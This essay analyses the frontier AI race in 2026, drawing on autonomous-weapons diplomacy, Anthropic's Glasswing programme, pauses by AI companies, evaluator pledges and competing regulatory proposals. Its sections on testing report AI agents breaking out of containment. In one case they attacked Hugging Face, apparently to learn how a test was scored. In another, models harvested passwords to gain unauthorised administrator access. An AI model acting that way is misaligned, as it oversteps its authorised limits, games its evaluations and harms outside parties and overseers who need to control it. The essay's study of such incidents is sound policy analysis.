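States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly to call for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons. The Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of that year.

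The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The members instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

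The members have made progress by moving from discussing the subject to drafting a text. But at their present pace, Russia and Ukraine could go through a dozen or more rounds of measure and countermeasure in two years.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A country fighting for its survival with drones was open to a limit on some of the weapons it might want. So a defender can build weapons while seeking an agreement to limit them, and a company that says it must keep building AI can't use the threat it faces as an excuse for not seeking a similar agreement.

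InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers now want willing states to write a treaty outside the convention. The landmine ban came about this way, after talks under the same convention produced only tighter rules. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. By contrast, an agreement on frontier AI could begin with only two countries, because so few have developers near the front, though those two have the most to give up.

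### How far frontier AI resembles drones

Ukraine knows who attacked it, whereas those building frontier AI mostly don't face a known attacker. In March 2022, 141 states voted at the UN to demand that Russia withdraw. An AI company usually faces competitors that have not attacked it, and each company can call the others the threat. The comparison with drones is closer when governments defend against hackers working for a hostile state, but even then they know only who is attacking their networks, not who would misuse a more powerful model.

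Ukraine is also already at war, so refusing to use drones could get its soldiers killed today, whereas most of the dangers that AI companies want to defend against are still in the future. Computer security is the exception, because attacks there are already under way. In other areas, the case for building AI is more like the case made by the countries that went back to landmines. Like the AI companies, those countries fear a particular rival and are preparing for an attack that may never come, so their case is weaker than Ukraine's.

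The greatest difference is how far the harm can spread. An FPV drone that goes wrong may kill people nearby, but it can't threaten people on another continent. Ukrainians bear most of the risk from their own country's drones, and they are also the people the drones protect. If a developer lost control of a sufficiently powerful AI system, it could endanger everyone, including people who had no part in the race and gained nothing from it. Drones can spread too. In July Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones, for a shipment to the US Army, and armed groups can copy designs from any battlefield. But each further attack requires more drones, while an AI model that escaped control could copy itself.

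A drone maker loses control of its product on delivery, and an enemy who captures a drone can take it apart. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse customers, monitor how they use it and change it later. The appeals court relied partly on this difference when it ruled against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it was enough that the company had trained Claude and could in theory send out updates. The maker of a frontier model therefore has more control than a drone maker over who uses its product, at least until someone steals it, but less over what the product does, since an ordinary FPV drone does not select targets its pilot never chose.

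The comparison with drones favours a joint exit from the AI race in only one respect, which is that compliance would be easier to verify. Factories and workshops make drones by the million from cheap parts, and a software update could let a piloted drone choose its own targets, so an inspector could not tell from examining a drone what it would be able to do a week later. Anews notes that even after a strike, public information does not always show how far a person was involved. Inspectors could, however, find most of the huge data centres that developers use to train frontier models and monitor how much computing each one did, though it would be harder to tell what the computing was for. Verification would become more difficult once developers could train dangerous models with far fewer chips, or once copies of a finished model had spread.

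## What happened when AI companies built for defence or held back

What AI companies did in 2026 adds to the evidence from bombs and drones on the argument from defence. Anthropic gave a dangerous model to defenders first, OpenAI promised to adopt one of Anthropic's safety practices, and both companies held back at times. Much else changed in the same months, so the effects of these choices are hard to isolate, and many of the figures come from companies with something to sell.

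### Did a head start help defenders?

Anthropic started Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Finding flaws proved easier than repairing them. Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. It had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* gives figures for these open-source findings, from discovery through to repair.

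| Open-source findings by May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 23,019 |
| Findings the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Serious findings that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

About 90 per cent of the checked findings were real. If those findings were typical of the rest, the scan had found about 5,600 serious flaws, and maintainers had repaired just over 1 per cent of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

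The repairs did not speed up much. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 26,153 findings by early September, of which 202 were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By 11 November, his count of fixes had reached only 217 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

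These counts leave out much of the partners' work. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than all the repairs Garrity counted. Unlike many open-source projects, Mozilla had engineers ready to do the work. Two versions earlier, Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The newer model probably explains much of the difference, though Mozilla may also have searched harder.

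In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the project a "fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Both could be right, because breaking into a network takes more than finding a flaw, but in that case the model's special skill was mainly useful for attack.

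A less capable model may even have led to more repairs. Techzine reports that customers of Claude Security, a product Anthropic built on its public model Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been less serious, and the customers were presumably repairing their own code. Still, if defenders can't keep up with the flaws they already know about, it isn't clear that they need a better model to find more.

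The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how fast people can use it. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws and maintainers can repair 20 a week. In a nine-week head start, they can repair 180, which leaves 820 for attackers to find when they get a similar model. Doubling the number of maintainers would get another 180 flaws repaired, but using a model that finds twice as many flaws would not increase the number repaired.

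Defenders had a head start of about nine weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public on 9 June, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an openly hostile account of the company. The same account says that a group on Discord gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. In its May update, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models (Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026)). It may have been close to finishing better safeguards at that point, or it may have released Fable 5 with weaker ones than it wanted.

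Other developers were also catching up. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on one index of general ability. That index doesn't measure skill at finding flaws, so it can't show when outsiders could match Mythos Preview.

Flaws remain dangerous until they are repaired. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in April that attackers would gain more than defenders at first, because organisations could not patch fast enough (IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026)). Anthropic admitted in May that a period of fast discovery and slow patching "presents new risks" (TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*). The company has since said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

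The head start helped organisations like Mozilla, which could act on what they learned, much more than it helped the volunteers who maintain widely used software. The argument from defence is about preventing attacks, but none of the counts measures how many attacks were prevented.

### A test that became an attack

To measure how well its model can break into computers, a company has to let it try. OpenAI was running such a test in July when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Amodei writes that they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Hugging Face had not agreed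 to take part in the test.

The immediate cause was poor containment. A properly isolated test might have done no harm, so the attack doesn't prove that testing such models safely is impossible. But other companies have had similar failures. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed that four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests. One found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more passwords and changed the system's settings. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 122 test runs in late July.

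A company that justifies a model by how it helps defenders therefore also has to count the harm caused by testing it. Releasing the model only to trusted partners does not reduce that harm, because it happens before the release.

The Hugging Face attack also served as a warning, and it did little harm. Amodei gave it as one of his reasons for calling for a slower pace. But the industry needed this warning only because it was building models that could carry out such attacks.

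### Did rivals copy safety practices?

The race to the top depends on rivals copying good practices. By March 2026, eleven other companies had safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic's example may have encouraged them, but they could also have taken the idea from METR, which proposed such policies in 2023.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They are a better test because the dates are close together. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman soon pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

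OpenAI had another reason to accept outside evaluators, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier and it needed to regain trust. That could explain why it wanted a new safeguard, but not why it chose the one Anthropic had just announced, so Anthropic's example probably had some effect. Making the same pledge is easier than carrying it out, and both companies should be judged by how much they let their evaluators see.

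OpenAI also planned to limit access, as Anthropic had with Glasswing. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have made the same choice because it faced the same danger. It had just rated Astra as its first model at the "critical" level of cyber risk.

Companies can copy weak practices as easily as strong ones, and Williams and Freund feared they would after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The quality of Anthropic's safety reports has also been uneven. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few participants and insufficiently detailed questions. A rival could copy the form of such a report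 and still lack a sound argument for safety.

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in the autumn. METR's researchers interviewed staff and studied about 11 weeks of internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

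McCandlish's reply points to a difficulty for the race to the top. Rivals can't copy what a company does, and the public can't judge it, unless the company discloses it. But a full account of how fast the company is moving, and why, may help its rivals move faster too.

### Did another competitor speed up the field?

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

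This is evidence that Anthropic sped up, but not that it made anyone else speed up. If AI tools caused most of the change, a company with no competitors might also have sped up, though it would have had less reason to use the tools so heavily. McCandlish's roadmap is better evidence of an effect on rivals. If Anthropic's methods would speed up other developers, any leak or departing employee could help them move faster. His claim also gives the company a respectable reason to keep trade secrets, so making it was not entirely against the company's interest.

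Release dates are limited evidence of whether rivalry speeds up AI development. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. The companies may well have been watching each other, but training a model takes much longer than that. A company can time an announcement in response to a rival without having finished the model any sooner.

The best evidence that Anthropic hasn't sped up AI development much is how close together the leading companies are. If the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the frontier might be only a few months behind where it is now if Anthropic had never existed. However, the others may be this close partly because Anthropic has been pushing them, and there is no way to test that.

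Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Even if she is right, the policy's two commitments to delay would not clearly apply, because both also depend on how competitors are doing.

### What rivals did during the pauses

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside cyber tests and some of its riskier training. OpenAI held back again in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic later postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January.

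| Who held back | What it stopped or delayed | What others released around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models, and later the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google began a run of Gemini 4 models in mid-October |
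| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Google released Gemini 4 Neon, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Rivals released models during every pause, but they would probably have released them anyway, because companies spend months preparing a model. To find out whether anyone reacted to a pause, an outsider would need to see what rivals decided to train next.

The two companies also kept selling new models despite their pauses. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol in the same month as its pause, and on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, limiting Mythos to vetted organisations. An Anthropic executive told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Anthropic has since put new frontier releases on hold until it can detect misuse better.

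Rivals also can't follow an example they don't know about. Anthropic disclosed its training delay in its prospectus in late October, but Amodei didn't explain it properly until 30 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that pauses without announcing it gives up its influence, as Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos without his colleagues ever learning why.

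The record is evidence against the fear that even a short pause would ruin a company. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it is still one of the leading developers. Anthropic disclosed its delay in its prospectus, and investors still bought a record amount of its shares in November. But these companies had a lot of money and paused only for weeks, so we can infer little about what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

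It is also hard to say how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. But if METR is right that the company's models are improving at twice their earlier rate, they would still improve about 1.8 times as fast as before in a year when all progress stopped for six weeks (2 × 46/52). The true reduction must be smaller, because Anthropic postponed only one stage of training and continued smaller experiments.

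A critic on social media suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and then presented the delay as a matter of conscience. The prospectus had already explained the delay as a way to protect the model from theft, so Amodei did not invent that reason afterwards. But theft would also have hurt Anthropic's business, so the delay is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than he suggests.

### The search for a joint slowdown

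In June Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. It compared this loosely to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he did not think the call was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

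In July, 1,134 staff, including people at OpenAI and Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Signing a letter is much easier than refusing to work, but this one showed each worker how many others shared her worries, which one engineer could not have done alone. In the German survey about flights, people badly overestimated how many others would choose the harmful option, and a public list of names can correct that kind of mistake.

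Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, went further when he resigned in September. UA.News reports that he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing towards AI that improves itself. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving that up makes his sincerity easier to believe than that of someone who criticises the race while being paid to take part in it.

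Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days of Coxon's resignation, and he used the phrase from the workers' letter. The workers may have influenced him, but the two reasons he gave were the speed of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face, and both would have worried him without the letter. Pressure from staff may have affected the timing of his essay more than his views.

Agreement among the heads of the companies was not enough. Trump dismissed the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said laboratories should police themselves without anybody's permission and without a cartel. The accord Trump signed two weeks later roughly matched Zuckerberg's position. It provided for internal controls and outside auditors at the companies, but it was voluntary and set no limit on speed.

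Competition law was another obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to produce less can be illegal even if they make it for good reasons. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino had published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026). The law therefore seems to make a pact harder but not impossible. A company that blames the law should be able to say which terms it would sign if the government allowed them.

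China's reaction was mixed. The *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan, but in September the Chinese government agreed to hold talks on AI with the United States. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them an AI dialogue in its statement.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei published his outline for a law, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They agreed that companies should have to prove a model safe before going further, but their plans differ on who would enforce this.

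Amodei wants Congress to regulate frontier AI development. Under his plan, developers would have to assess the risks before each major training run, a government agency or licensed tester could block dangerous models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, with exceptions for safety work. He compares this to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. To slow frontier development as a whole, the law could cap the computing power companies use to develop new capabilities or, as he prefers, forbid them to pass certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards.

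Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is a rough measure of how much longer the company thinks it can wait when everyone has to do the same.

Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, so the company is asking for shared limits rather than a single project. Constantin points out that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

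One proposal is to measure progress partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, the same as picking at random from ten options. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI has begun to publish its scores, though they are commercially sensitive.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways. For example, models cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models both give the word "pacing" a probability of one in 16. If one treats the word as a single piece, it has a perplexity of 16 on that word. If the other splits it into two pieces, each with a probability of one in four, it has a perplexity of 4. Companies could solve this by using the same test text and counting by the letter. A harder problem is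 that a score for predicting text doesn't show whether a model will attack a computer it was told to leave alone. OpenAI would therefore use other tests as well, and wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

Neither plan would bind a Chinese company. If American developers are six to twelve months ahead, a wait of 60 to 90 days equals a sixth to a half of their lead. The wait would shrink the lead by less than that, because a company could keep doing research with its older models. But it would lose time again with each new model. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips.

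Other critics thought the plans were far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), safety experts said Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Trump dismissed these ideas, but Congress may still take up some version of them, because calls for new restrictions are growing and Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon.

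### Who gains from a slower pace?

Many critics think the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that big laboratories can afford large legal teams, and that rules written around them would keep everyone else out of the market. He also complains that Amodei talks a lot about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

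Some facts fit this suspicion. Amodei's essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. One point in dispute was whether federal rules would override state laws. But in November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. That position is less convenient for Anthropic, which would have to obey up to 50 sets of rules.

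The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He says companies usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. That is a fair point about Amodei's essays, but not about the draft bill, which the public saw only because of a leak.

A company can believe what it says about the danger and still profit from the remedy, so its motives don't settle whether the remedy is good. It is more useful to ask which companies each rule would burden most. Compulsory tests and audits cost a small company a larger share of its income, so they favour the leaders unless the law exempts firms far from the frontier. The 60-to-90-day wait could do the opposite. If it applied only to a model more capable than any before it, the leader would have to wait while a follower with a slightly weaker model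 carried on and caught up. If it applied to any large improvement on a company's own last model, everyone would wait and the leader would keep its place. Congress would have to choose between these versions, and Anthropic's lobbying for one or the other would be revealing.
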